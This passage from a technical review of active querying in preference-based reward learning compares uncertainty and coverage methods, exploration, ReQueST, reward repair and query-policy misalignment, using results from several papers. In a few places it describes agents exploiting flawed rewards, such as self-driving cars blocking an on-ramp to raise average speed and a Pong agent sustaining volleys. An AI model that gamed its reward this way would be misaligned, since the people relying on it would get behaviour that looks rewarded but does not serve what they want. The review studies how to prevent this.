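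Two adjustments gradually shift the method from favouring coverage to favouring uncertainty. The method holds back some of the labels and uses them to correct overconfident predictions. A model with few labels usually predicts badly, so after the correction it is about equally uncertain everywhere. This makes $U$ almost constant, so only coverage matters. The method also sets the range of $k$ to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples. This distance shrinks as labels accumulate, until each example covers little more than itself and the method picks the most uncertain examples.

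These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, as the average difference in accuracy from random selection, in percentage points:

| Method | Few labels | Medium | Many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.8 | −1.6 | +2.2 |
| Margin between the top two classes | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 |
| Coverage alone | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 |

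The pattern was less consistent on other datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, entropy beat random selection even with few labels. Bae and colleagues also set the boundaries between few, medium and many labels by hand, and they describe each range by which kind of method wins in it. The table therefore shows that the best strategy changes, but not how to predict when to switch.

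### Few labels in preference learning

Preference learning can differ from image classification, so experiments with preferences are more relevant. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, chose queries from fixed recordings of behaviour and trained the agent on the same recordings, so the pool of possible queries didn't change as the agent learned.

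One test by Shin and colleagues shows both of Clarke's limits. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they began with 25, 50 or 100 random queries before choosing any by ensemble disagreement. Active querying did better each time, but its lead was largest with 50 initial queries. They suggest that 25 were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without any selection. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because they used only three random seeds and a synthetic annotator.

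Shin and colleagues also had six people each answer 100 random queries about a robot that had to reach a goal in a maze. They then trained reward models on 15 of each person's answers, chosen either at random or by one of several active methods. Choosing queries live was impractical because the ensemble couldn't update quickly enough between questions.

Agents averaged 119.75 with random queries. The paper reports an average of 117.25 for ensemble disagreement, although the six individual scores average 117.75. An agent trained on the true reward scored 134.6. Random querying scored higher for four of the six people, and disagreement scored higher for the other two, in one case by only 0.01. The average difference between the individual scores is 2.0, with a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be due to chance. When the 15 queries were drawn from all 600 answers pooled, agents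 scored 122.5 with random querying and 122.6 with disagreement.

Shin and colleagues blame the small pool, since 100 queries leave little to choose from. Their simulations give this some support. On the same maze, again with 15 labels but with a synthetic annotator and the full set of recordings, querying by disagreement got 86.4% of the way from the performance of a random policy to that of one trained on the true reward, compared with 71.6% for random querying. That would be a real gain from very few labels, and evidence against any fixed minimum number of labels, such as 50.

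But the gain depended on the learning algorithm used to train the agent. With a different algorithm, random querying reached 41.1% and disagreement 33.1%, while an ensemble that chose queries by the same formula as BALD reached 115.4%. These are averages over three seeds, and such large swings make any of the differences hard to trust.

The gain can also be small when labels are plentiful, as in the entropy test by Adikari and colleagues. Their system picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed, and over five seeds this was consistently but only slightly better than uniform sampling. In a separate test, 260 labels per annotator were enough for adequate behaviour, and their default was 3,900, so a lack of labels probably doesn't explain the modest gain. Uniform queries may already have provided most of the information the reward model needed, or the entropy method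 may have selected too many evenly matched pairs.

The length of the clips made a bigger difference. With 300 queries per annotator, clips of 50 steps led to better final behaviour than clips of 35 steps or a single step, although the shorter clips gave faster progress at first. Adikari and colleagues conclude that how much behaviour each query covers matters more than which clips it contains. However, they compared clip lengths at an equal number of queries, and longer clips take a person more time to watch.

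### Starting at random and switching later

The simplest remedy for unreliable early estimates is to start with random or deliberately varied queries. Choosing varied queries requires a measure of similarity that works before there are any labels, such as one based on features learned from unlabelled behaviour. On Quadruped, choosing queries for coverage did no better than choosing them at random, but the budgets were 1,000 or 2,000 labels. Judging by the image results, coverage would help little with budgets that large, so it could still help with the first few dozen labels.

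Knowing when to switch is harder. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, which chooses between strategies for small and large budgets by comparing them with random selection. Bae and colleagues tried to replicate it and got very inconsistent estimates. They also object that it retrains the model many times and holds back a good part of the labels for testing, which is a problem when labels are scarce.

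In reward modelling, answers from the random phase can be used to test whether disagreement is a useful way to choose queries, and all of them can still be used for training. Before each answer arrives, the system can record the ensemble's prediction and how much its members disagree. If the predictions are wrong no more often on pairs with high disagreement than on the rest, there is no reason yet to choose queries by disagreement. Twenty answers give only a rough indication, and ties need separate treatment because they have no winner to predict.

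Switching to active querying later doesn't help if the task is nearly finished by then, so one needs to estimate how many labels there are to save. Running random querying to the end and counting the labels gives an estimate, but only after the labels for that task have been collected. This makes sense for someone who will train many similar agents, or who can use a synthetic annotator on a similar task. Otherwise, one can watch the agent's performance during the random phase. If it is already levelling off near the target after 50 labels, active querying can save very few. If it is still far below the target and rising slowly, active querying may save hundreds.

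When Adikari and colleagues answered the queries themselves, each annotator gave 200 labels in under half an hour. Needing a quarter fewer labels would save each of them at most seven and a half minutes.

### What counts as an easy reward

One objection is that realistic rewards are not easy to learn. CartPole and a 16-cell grid are toy environments, and nobody expects 30 comparisons to capture what people want from a household robot. If so, Clarke's explanation accounts for his own results but has little bearing on the tasks reward modelling is meant for. Clarke was unsure how far his findings would carry over and called for more realistic environments.

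A reward can be complicated to describe and still be easy to learn, although the objection is right about the toy examples. The relevant measure is how many random labels it takes to train a good enough agent, which depends on more than the reward. A strong pretrained model may need few labels to learn a complicated preference. A stricter performance target makes the same reward harder to learn, because fixing the last few mistakes may depend on distinctions that random queries seldom test.

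Sometimes no labels are needed at all, as with the untrained reward models that could solve Acrobot. Shin and colleagues checked for this on 17 standard tasks with recorded behaviour. They replaced every reward with zero or with the average reward, trained an agent, and compared it with one trained on the true reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with recordings of moderately skilled behaviour, the agent trained on the true reward scored 1,152 and the one trained on the constant average scored 1,193. On the maze they later used with people, the scores were 134.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the constant reward.

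Shin and colleagues used only five of the 17 tasks as their main tests of reward learning, because the loss on the other 12 was too small. Those 12 were easy because the learning algorithm stays close to the recorded actions, so good recordings produce a good agent whatever the reward.

In the simple model at the start of this section, a reward is easy to learn if $N$ is not much larger than $n_0$. If $n_0$ is 50 and each chosen query is worth two random ones, active querying saves no labels on a task that needs 50 random labels or fewer. It saves 25% of the labels on a task that needs 100, and about 45% on one that needs 500. A task with a budget of 100 labels may therefore count as easy here even if the final behaviour looks impressive.

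A reward can also be easier to learn from a person's answers than from a synthetic annotator's. In the one-goal gridworld, the synthetic annotator rates any two clips that miss the goal as a tie. A person would probably prefer the clip that ends closer to the goal, and many more random pairs would then have a winner. Clarke said in hindsight that such sparse rewards were far from ideal for his experiments, because the preferences they produce are unlike a person's.

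## What if the agent rarely does anything informative?

Active querying can save more labels when the reward is hard to learn, but only if the agent sometimes does something informative. An acquisition function can only choose from clips that the agent has produced and the system has drawn into the pool. Clarke calls exploration doubly hard because the agent first has to reach the unusual part of the environment, and then the random draw of candidate pairs has to include a clip of it. This was the last of his seven explanations for the mixed results of 2017.

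### How often an informative clip enters the pool

Suppose a share $q$ of all clips is informative, and the system draws clips independently. A set of $n$ pairs contains $2n$ clips, so the probability that it includes at least one informative clip is

$$1 - (1-q)^{2n}.$$

Suppose $q = 1\%$ of clips are informative and the annotator labels five pairs per round. Five random pairs include an informative clip with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. With ten candidate pairs for every label, the pool has 50 pairs and the probability rises to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An acquisition function that always recognised an informative clip would show one to the annotator in about 63% of rounds. If only 0.1% of clips are informative, the pool includes one in about 10% of rounds, and even a perfect acquisition function has nothing useful to choose in the rest.

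When informative clips are common, random querying finds them too. If 30% of clips are informative, five random pairs include at least one 97% of the time. Active querying can help most when informative clips are rare enough for random selection to miss but common enough to appear in the candidate pool. With five labels and a pool of 50 candidate pairs, the gap between the pool's chance of containing an informative clip and random selection's chance of finding one is largest when about 2.5% of clips are informative. The pool then contains one 92% of the time, while random selection finds one 23% of the time.

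This range moves down as the number of rounds grows, because each round draws a new pool:

| Share of informative clips | Five random pairs | Pool of 50 pairs | Random pairs over 20 rounds | Pools over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 18% |

The figures for the pool are upper limits on what active querying can find. If no ensemble member has trained on a clip of the relevant kind, they may all score such a clip like any other, and BALD will then pass over it. One informative clip is also rarely enough for the model to learn the reward.

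Real clips aren't independent either, since many come from the same episode. Suppose the buffer holds ten episodes of equal length, and each has a 1% chance of being informative from start to finish. On average, 1% of clips are still informative. But the pool can contain an informative clip only if at least one of the ten episodes is informative, so the probability that it contains one drops from 63% to just under 10%. The probability that five random pairs include one is about 6%. The most that active querying could gain over random querying shrinks from 54 percentage points to about three.

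A larger pool from the same ten episodes wouldn't help, because 100 clips already cover nearly all of them. The system needs more episodes, or more varied ones. An informative episode fills about a tenth of the pool with similar clips, so a large query batch may use several labels on the same event.

### A gridworld with lava

Clarke tested his seventh explanation by adding a lava cell near the goal of his four-by-four grid. Stepping on the lava gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. In a simulation with an agent that moved at random, around 95% of clips had a total reward of zero, 1% had a positive total and 4% had a negative total.

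With these shares, only about one random pair in ten has a winner, and one in fifty includes a clip that reaches the goal. Random querying would therefore need 50 labels on average to find the first such clip. A perfect selector with five labels per round and pools of 50 pairs would need about 1.6 rounds, or eight labels. These figures apply only until the agent starts to learn, but they put the task well inside the middle range.

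Over three random seeds, active querying needed fewer labels than random querying. Clarke took this as good evidence that the uncertainty estimates were good enough to help here, and that enough informative clips reached the pool. Apart from the CartPole test with artificial duplicates, this was his only experiment in which active querying outperformed random querying.

He had also shortened each clip in this experiment to a single step, because he had realised that most of the information about the task was in single moves. This makes it hard to compare the result with the one-goal grid, where 17% of the clips reached the goal. In a ten-step episode that ends at the goal, one in ten one-step clips shows the success, compared with one in two five-step clips. So the shorter clips may have done as much as the lava to make informative clips rare and give active querying its advantage. On Atari,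 Christiano and colleagues compared clips instead of individual states, and they note that this is why ties never made up a large majority of their data.

Variation ratios did much worse than the other active methods, which surprised Clarke. A likely explanation is the large number of ties. Nine in ten random pairs here consist of two clips with zero reward, and variation ratios keeps favouring ties even after the reward model has learned to predict them. Suppose two members of the ensemble give predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 for a more useful pair. Variation ratios scores this pair at 0.4 and a predicted tie at 0.5, so it picks the tie. BALD scores the useful pair at 0.30 bits and the tie at zero.

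Random querying also did worse with an ensemble than with a single reward model, although averaging several networks usually helps. This may be chance, since three seeds are very few for a method this unstable. The advantage of active querying may be chance for the same reason. Clarke was also unsure how often rare behaviour would be a problem elsewhere.

### Enduro and the value of partial progress

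Enduro, one of the Atari games in the 2017 study, is a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely passes one, so it rarely does anything informative. The synthetic annotator compared clips by the game's score, so two clips without a pass tied, even if one car had come much closer to passing. The agent therefore learned little from the labels. A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trained on the true score, had the same difficulty. Clarke argues that active querying could not have helped, because few or none of the clips showed good driving.

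The agent got much further with feedback from human contractors because they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. It outperformed A3C and roughly matched published results for a deep Q-network. Only one run used human feedback, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Whether a clip is informative depends on the annotator as well as the agent. Suppose an agent passes a car in 0.1% of its clips and gains on a car in 20%. If the annotator rewards only passes, about one random pair of clips in 500 has a winner, compared with about one in three if the annotator also rewards gaining on a car. Experiments with a sparse synthetic reward may therefore exaggerate how often exploration holds back reward modelling. But people can only reward differences they can see, and Clarke points out that random exploration may not produce any on some tasks.

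### Searching a larger pool

It helps to estimate how rare informative clips are before choosing a remedy. If someone watches 300 random clips from many different episodes and finds nothing informative, the true share is probably below 1%, because at 1% they would find nothing only 5% of the time. Watching 300 clips of one to two seconds each takes five to ten minutes.

If informative clips are rare but do occur, the system can draw more candidate pairs. For a 95% chance of including at least one informative clip, the pool needs about 150 independent pairs when 1% of clips are informative and about 1,500 when 0.1% are. With five labels per round, that means 30 or 300 candidate pairs per label, compared with ten in the 2017 system.

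Ranking the pairs takes less computation than you might expect from their number, because each member of the ensemble has to score a clip only once. Predicting the answer to a pair then takes a subtraction and a logistic function. For 3,000 clips, an ensemble of five computes 15,000 clip scores and can then rank all 4.5 million pairs with simple arithmetic. But a million clips make 500 billion pairs, which is too many to search in full in practice.

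Clarke suggested two shortcuts for large collections of clips but tested neither. The first pairs every clip with the same reference clip, so $n$ clips give only $n$ candidate pairs. The second replaces the Elo-style preference model with TrueSkill, a rating system that would keep a separate uncertainty estimate for each clip, as it normally does for each player.

Both shortcuts can miss how the scores of two clips are related. Suppose one ensemble member scores clips A and B at 3, another scores them at 0, and both members score the reference clip at 0. A and B each look very uncertain when paired with the reference clip. But both members predict a tie between A and B, so a system that paired its two most uncertain clips would waste the label.

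A larger pool also gives a faulty acquisition function more chances to select poor queries. If the ensemble overestimates its uncertainty about strange but irrelevant movements, a pool of 1,500 candidates will include stranger ones than a pool of 50. Even a large pool contains only behaviour that the agent has already shown.

### Demonstrations

A person can supply the missing behaviour by performing the task. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on Atari, so their agent didn't have to discover everything by chance. But good demonstrations are hard to get and sometimes impossible. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

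Demonstrations also tend to leave out mistakes. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) first trained a reward model on demonstrations of a simple navigation task. The demonstrator went up and to the right to reach a goal and never entered the trap beyond it. With no data on the trap, the reward model predicted high rewards for continuing in the same direction past the goal. Demonstrations have to include failures, or the system has to find them another way.

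### Exploring before asking

Another remedy is the exploration phase that PEBBLE agents went through in the Quadruped comparison. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert,$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s$ among all those the agent has visited. A state whose $k$-th neighbour is at a distance of 1 earns 0, and one whose $k$-th neighbour is at 0.1 earns −2.3.

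Across ten runs on Quadruped with 1,400 queries, this exploration, which lasted 10,000 steps, made learning faster and improved the final behaviour. Adding it to a version of the 2017 system also helped on Quadruped and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Better queries may not explain the whole benefit, because the agent also starts with weights that already produce coherent movement, and PEBBLE can reuse the exploratory experience to train it. An experiment to separate these effects would have to keep those weights and that experience but draw the first queries from random behaviour.

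Exploration didn't always make active querying worthwhile. Uncertainty methods had an advantage on Quadruped but not on Walker or Cheetah, a simulated runner. All three agents had explored first, so this fits the explanation that active querying helps little when the reward is simpler.

An agent rewarded for novelty may mostly find behaviour that has nothing to do with the task. A racing agent, for example, can find many new ways to leave the road without ever passing a car. Distance between states may also be a poor measure of the differences a person would notice. On a real robot, searching for new states can cause damage.

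Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, try to keep exploration relevant by training several agents at once. One agent, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The others also get a bonus for behaving differently from one another:

$$\hat r + \lambda \log q(i \mid s),$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability with which a separate network, the discriminator, identifies agent $i$ from the state $s$. If it is 95% sure, $\log q$ is −0.05, and if it is only 50% sure, −0.69. An agent gets the bonus only while its predicted return stays above a set fraction of the anchor's. The annotator then compares clips across agents, which makes the differences easier to see.

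Driss and colleagues also tried to get this variety from an ordinary ensemble, by giving each agent its own reward model. The agents behaved much alike, and the method did about as well as one with a single agent and no estimate of uncertainty. So disagreement within an ensemble can do little to produce new clips even when it helps rank existing ones. With the explicit bonus, the agents learned more from limited feedback and coped better with wrong answers about similar clips, though all the feedback was simulated.

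Training a population of agents multiplies the computation. The return threshold can also exclude the most informative behaviour. If the reward model wrongly gives low scores to a whole part of the environment, an agent that enters that part loses its bonus and goes back to the behaviour that already scores well.

### Synthesising hypothetical behaviour

Reddy and colleagues avoid waiting for the agent altogether. Their method, ReQueST, constructs the behaviour it wants to ask about.

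1. It collects experience without feedback and trains a model of how the environment works.
2. It uses this model to construct a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$. Here $J$ is an acquisition function, and $p(\tau)$ is the model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is.
3. The annotator marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model trains on the answers.
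4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the annotator is satisfied with the reward model.

The method constructs a trajectory for each of four acquisition functions. The first selects for disagreement within an ensemble. The second selects for high predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model overrates. The third selects for low predicted reward, which finds likely dangers, and the fourth selects for behaviour unlike anything the annotator has seen.

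In the navigation task, the agent started in a corner far from the trap during training and near the trap during testing. Two baselines queried only real behaviour from the training environment, and neither learned to recognise any unsafe states. Their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without visiting any during training, and its agent never entered the trap. The results come from three seeds and a simulated annotator.

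The task favoured synthesis by design. With $\lambda = 0$, a query could place the agent anywhere on the map in one impossible jump, so finding the trap took no exploration. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the same environment used for training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines on navigation and handwritten digits, and sometimes did worse.

Car Racing, a video game whose training and test environments are the same, is a better test of rare behaviour. The baselines seldom left the road, so they collected few examples of unsafe driving. ReQueST did better, and removing the search for low predicted reward hurt its performance most. It also did better than a version that used random trajectories from the same environment model, so choosing queries still helped when the system could generate them freely. But the first constructed trajectories were incomprehensible,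 even with a high $\lambda$. Reddy and colleagues had to start each one from a real state and keep it within what was possible under the model, which limits how far a query can depart from known behaviour.

The environment model can also take more human time than it saves. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) applied ReQueST with real people to a task where an agent collects apples in a three-dimensional arena. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the model and 10 hours giving feedback on rewards, so halving the feedback would have saved only 3% of the total time. The exploration is easier to justify if safety is the main concern, since the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, or if many tasks share one model. With 20 tasks, it would take eight hours per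 task. The agent still ate only two of the three apples on average.

### Starting from a flawed reward

Sometimes a person can write a roughly correct reward function, and the rare information is about its mistakes. Preference-based reward repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trains an agent on this flawed reward. An annotator then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The method uses the annotator's answers to train a correction to the reward, then repeats the cycle.

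Training an agent on the flawed reward makes rare behaviour common. In one of the four test environments, the written reward favours a high average speed, so self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp and keep other traffic out. A random agent might hardly ever do this, but an agent trained on the flawed reward does it regularly. Its behaviour can then be compared with the reference policy's.

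Over three seeds with simulated preferences, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four environments. One alternative also corrected the written reward, but it chose queries by uncertainty from the current agent's behaviour alone, and still lacked guidance on where to explore after many comparisons. Part of the method's improvement came from a special training loss that mainly lowers rewards the written function had set too high. Without this loss, reward correction was less stable and produced worse agents.

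The method needs a written reward to start from, which rules out tasks where nobody can supply one. It also needs a reference policy, though in a further test it matched or beat the alternatives even with a random one. The comparisons cover whole trajectories, which last 5,760 steps in a task that involves giving insulin to a diabetic patient. A person would find those much harder to judge than a two-second clip. In the same task, training an agent for longer on the repaired reward eventually made its behaviour worse. The full algorithm can switch to other pairs of policies when the reference policy gives too little information, but the experiments left this out because it was intractable in complex environments. They don't test what happens when neither the agent nor the reference policy does anything informative.

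## What goes wrong when the agent's own behaviour dominates the queries?

Once an agent has learned something, it mostly does what the reward model already scores highly, so most of its clips show that behaviour. If the reward model undervalues part of the environment, the agent avoids that part and the annotator never gets to correct the score.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal by a road or a bridge. The true total reward is 5 for the road and 8 for the bridge, and the reward model uses the same scale.

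1. In the first round, the robot happens to take only the road. The annotator compares road clips, and the reward model learns to score the trip at 5.
2. No label covers the bridge, so its score depends on the network's starting weights and on how the network generalises from the road. Say it comes out at 3.
3. The robot trains on these scores and settles on the road.
4. The next clips show the road again. The new labels refine the road's score, and the bridge stays at 3.

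The robot loses 3 points on every trip, but the data contain no sign of this. The reward model predicts the annotator's answers well, and the robot earns the highest predicted reward available.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the bridge were really worth 2 and the reward model scored it at 9, the robot would cross it. The annotator could then compare a crossing with an older road clip and prefer the road, provided the pool still held some road clips. If the pool holds only the latest behaviour, almost every pair consists of two crossings, and the answers don't show which route is better.

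Agents usually act with some randomness, which can break the loop if labels arrive early enough. Suppose the robot takes the bridge with probability $1/(1+e^{2/\tau})$, where 2 is the predicted gap between the routes and a smaller $\tau$ means less random behaviour. At $\tau = 1$ it crosses on 12% of trips, and about 21 of 100 random pairs of trips compare the two routes. At $\tau = 0.5$ between three and four do, and at $\tau = 0.25$ about 1,500 pairs are needed to expect one such comparison.

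Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 early passes over the first Atari labels to make the agent less likely to settle irreversibly on a bad policy. This helps only with behaviour that those labels cover.

Retraining the reward model from scratch may also help by chance. Each reset gives the bridge a new arbitrary score, whereas a warm start keeps the old one. One high score is enough to send the robot across, so if one reset in five produces a high score, the chance of at least one crossing in ten rounds is 89%.

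The underlying problem is that the labelled behaviour differs from the behaviour whose scores matter. This can happen in three ways:

- *Labels from old behaviour*: the agent has changed since the annotator saw it.
- *Labels only from current behaviour*: the reward model is accurate where the agent is now and unreliable elsewhere.
- *Labels skewed by the acquisition function*: the pool is representative, but the queries chosen from it are not.

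### Labels from old behaviour

In one of their 2017 ablations, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead of throughout it, with 700 labels per robot task and 5,000 per Atari game. The paper describes the performance as poor but shows the results only as learning curves, averaged over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games. As the agent's behaviour changed, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour.

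On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This is probably because an untrained agent often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little about scoring. A safe volley would then get about as much predicted reward as anything else.

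Contractors' working habits can cause a milder version of the same problem. In the 2017 experiments, contractors labelled at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow range of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues list this, labelling errors and disagreements between contractors as possible reasons why human feedback on Atari often did only as well as synthetic feedback with 40% fewer labels. They also attribute irregular progress on Hopper, the one-legged robot, to a contractor who departed from the labelling schedule.

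Collecting labels throughout training doesn't guarantee that they cover the agent's current behaviour. PEBBLE and many later systems are off-policy, meaning that the agent keeps learning from old experience, and they draw their queries from that experience too. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why elaborate ways of choosing queries often do little better than random selection. The annotator's answers may improve the reward model overall, but they concern behaviour that the agent has already given up.

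The first demonstration is a small navigation task limited to eight comparisons. Random selection and ensemble disagreement both tended to pick clips from places the current agent was unlikely to visit. Choosing recent clips instead made the agent learn faster.

Hu and colleagues then changed only the way PEBBLE chose queries on three simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. They restricted the pool to the agent's most recent trajectories and picked clips from it at random. On most tasks, this pool held ten trajectories, compared with 100 in their standard PEBBLE settings. The queried behaviour became much more probable under the current policy, and the agents learned considerably more from the same number of labels.

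The complete method also trains the agent more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. With 100 labels on Walker, its average return was 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. These figures don't isolate the effect of query choice. In the ablations, querying recent behaviour helped by itself, but the full improvement also depended on training the agent on recent experience.

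The pool can also be too small, because clips from very few trajectories tend to look alike and the reward model learns little from comparing them. But a pool of 50 trajectories removed the advantage on one task, a running version of Quadruped, probably because the pool included too much old behaviour.

This explanation works even if the uncertainty estimates are good, but it can't account for the mixed results of 2017. The 2017 system was *on-policy*, meaning it learned from the agent's current behaviour, and Hu and colleagues point out that such systems also draw their queries from that behaviour.

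### Why staying close to the agent is not enough

Hu and colleagues support their method with an error bound. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the states and actions of the current policy, and the agent's estimate of its future learned reward is wrong by at most $\alpha$. The error in its estimate of future *true* reward is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

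where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the total. Small errors on the agent's usual path therefore matter a great deal, which is a good reason to spend labels there.

However, the bound covers only the current policy. The robot on the road could have $\epsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 0$, and so estimate the road's value perfectly, while still undervaluing the bridge by 5.

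Hu and colleagues tried to label a wider range of behaviour by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from all stored experience, but performance declined. They argue that such queries find good behaviour only by chance. Their test didn't cover behaviour the agent had never tried, because stored experience contains only what it has already done. If the agent has never crossed the bridge, for example, no number of queries from stored experience can correct the bridge's score.

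The case for a wider range of labels is stronger when someone wants to reuse the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and used them to train new agents from random starting weights. They call the original agent the sampler, because it supplied the clips, and the new agent the relearner. If the reward model has captured the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

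The test used HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, with 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons collected over 50 rounds. The number of labels stayed the same, but the sampler trained for longer between rounds in some versions, up to a total of eight million steps. Each amount of sampler training had ten reward models, with five new agents trained on each model.

More training improved the sampler but made the relearners worse. With eight million steps, the labelled clips mostly showed high-reward running, whereas with one million they were spread much more evenly from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and learned too little about the transition from bad to good, which the sampler had already made but a new agent still has to go through.

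Some arithmetic makes the suggestion plausible. Suppose the sampler takes a million steps to learn to run well. If its training lasts a million steps, all 2,000 comparisons come from the learning phase, but if training lasts eight million steps, only 250 do.

In a ten-by-ten grid with one rewarding corner, however, training the sampler for longer did not significantly worsen the relearners. McKinney and colleagues think gradual decline is unlikely in such a task because the sampler either finds the best route or explores too little and fails completely. They did not directly test their explanation for HalfCheetah, for example by adding clips of poor running to the labelled data.

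A second grid shows another way for a new agent to fail. It has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the true reward favours staying in the inner one. Samplers usually stayed there, so the labels covered the outer room poorly, and a single reward model sometimes gave cells there very high scores by accident. With a single model, almost as many relearners did substantially worse than their samplers as did substantially better, and those that did worse got almost no reward. With an ensemble of five, every relearner in a 20-seed experiment did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble hardly changed the samplers' performance.

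Averaging helps here because the networks rarely make the same error. If one network wrongly scores a cell at 10 and the other four score it at 0, the average is 2, which may be too low to attract the agent. But averaging also makes lucky errors rarer, such as a high score for the unexplored bridge, so an ensemble does little to keep the agent from missing opportunities.

### When to stay close and when to spread the labels

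Hu and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues reached opposing findings because they measured different things. Hu and colleagues measured the agent trained alongside the reward model, which only needs the reward model to guide improvement from its current behaviour. McKinney and colleagues also measured new agents, which start from different behaviour.

Querying near the agent's current behaviour makes sense if labels are scarce and the trained agent is the only product. But the labels also have to cover poor and middling behaviour if people will use the reward model to train a larger agent, try another learning algorithm or move to a changed environment. The same applies if the agent restarts from scratch in every round. Clarke's agent did, so the clips of unskilled behaviour in his pool were not wasted.

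The conflict is smaller if labelling keeps pace with the agent. Hu and colleagues query recent behaviour but keep the old labels in the training data, so if queries follow the agent from its first attempts to skilled behaviour, the reward model ends up with labels from each stage. On HalfCheetah, the harm came when the sampler improved so much between rounds that most of the labels arrived after it could already run. A system can therefore query current behaviour and still get varied labels, provided it collects enough of them while the agent is still improving. This compromise is untested in both papers, since Hu and colleagues didn't train new agents on their reward models.

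### Labels skewed by the acquisition function

In active querying, the acquisition function is designed to pick an unrepresentative sample, even from a perfectly representative pool. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the labelled queries, which is no longer an estimate of the average loss over the pool.

Suppose the pool contains 90 easy pairs with a loss of 0.1 each and ten hard pairs with a loss of 1 each, so the average loss is 0.19. If the acquisition function picks a hard pair half the time, the average loss over the pairs it picks is 0.55. Training then puts too much weight on hard pairs.

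*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows how to correct this by weighting the loss on each query. If the system chooses one query, the weight is $1/(Nq)$, where $N$ is the pool size and $q$ is the probability of picking that query. In the example, each hard pair has a probability of 0.05 and a weight of 0.2, while each easy pair has a probability of about 0.0056 and a weight of 1.8. The expected weighted loss is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, which is the correct average.

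With more than one label, the calculation has to allow for the shrinking pool. If the system chooses $M$ queries in total, the weight of the $m$-th is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability of choosing that query at that step. Every weight is 1 if the choice is random, and also if the whole pool has labels. If the system in the example chooses ten queries, a hard pair chosen first gets a weight of 0.27.

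The correction requires every remaining query to have some chance of selection. An acquisition function that always picks the highest-scoring query gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for queries it could never choose. Farquhar and colleagues suggest sampling queries with probabilities that rise with their scores, or choosing uniformly at random some of the time.

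In 1992 MacKay argued from a Bayesian point of view that no correction is needed for how queries are chosen, because an answer is the same evidence about the parameters whatever the reason for asking. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this assumes the model can represent the truth. For example, a straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the choice of data determines where it fits badly.

In experiments, weighting clearly improved linear regression, which came close to the best possible fit with few labels. But for neural networks that classified images, it made no difference or did slight harm, even though it removed the bias. A network usually fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. Active learning picks harder examples, which biases the training loss upward. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can leave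 a worse model.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't test reward models, but their results suggest leaving the labels unweighted when training a neural reward model on a small budget. Weighting may be worth trying for a reward built from a few fixed features. Weighting can only restore the pool's proportions, so it can't help if the pool has no bridge crossings.

### When mutual information does worse than chance

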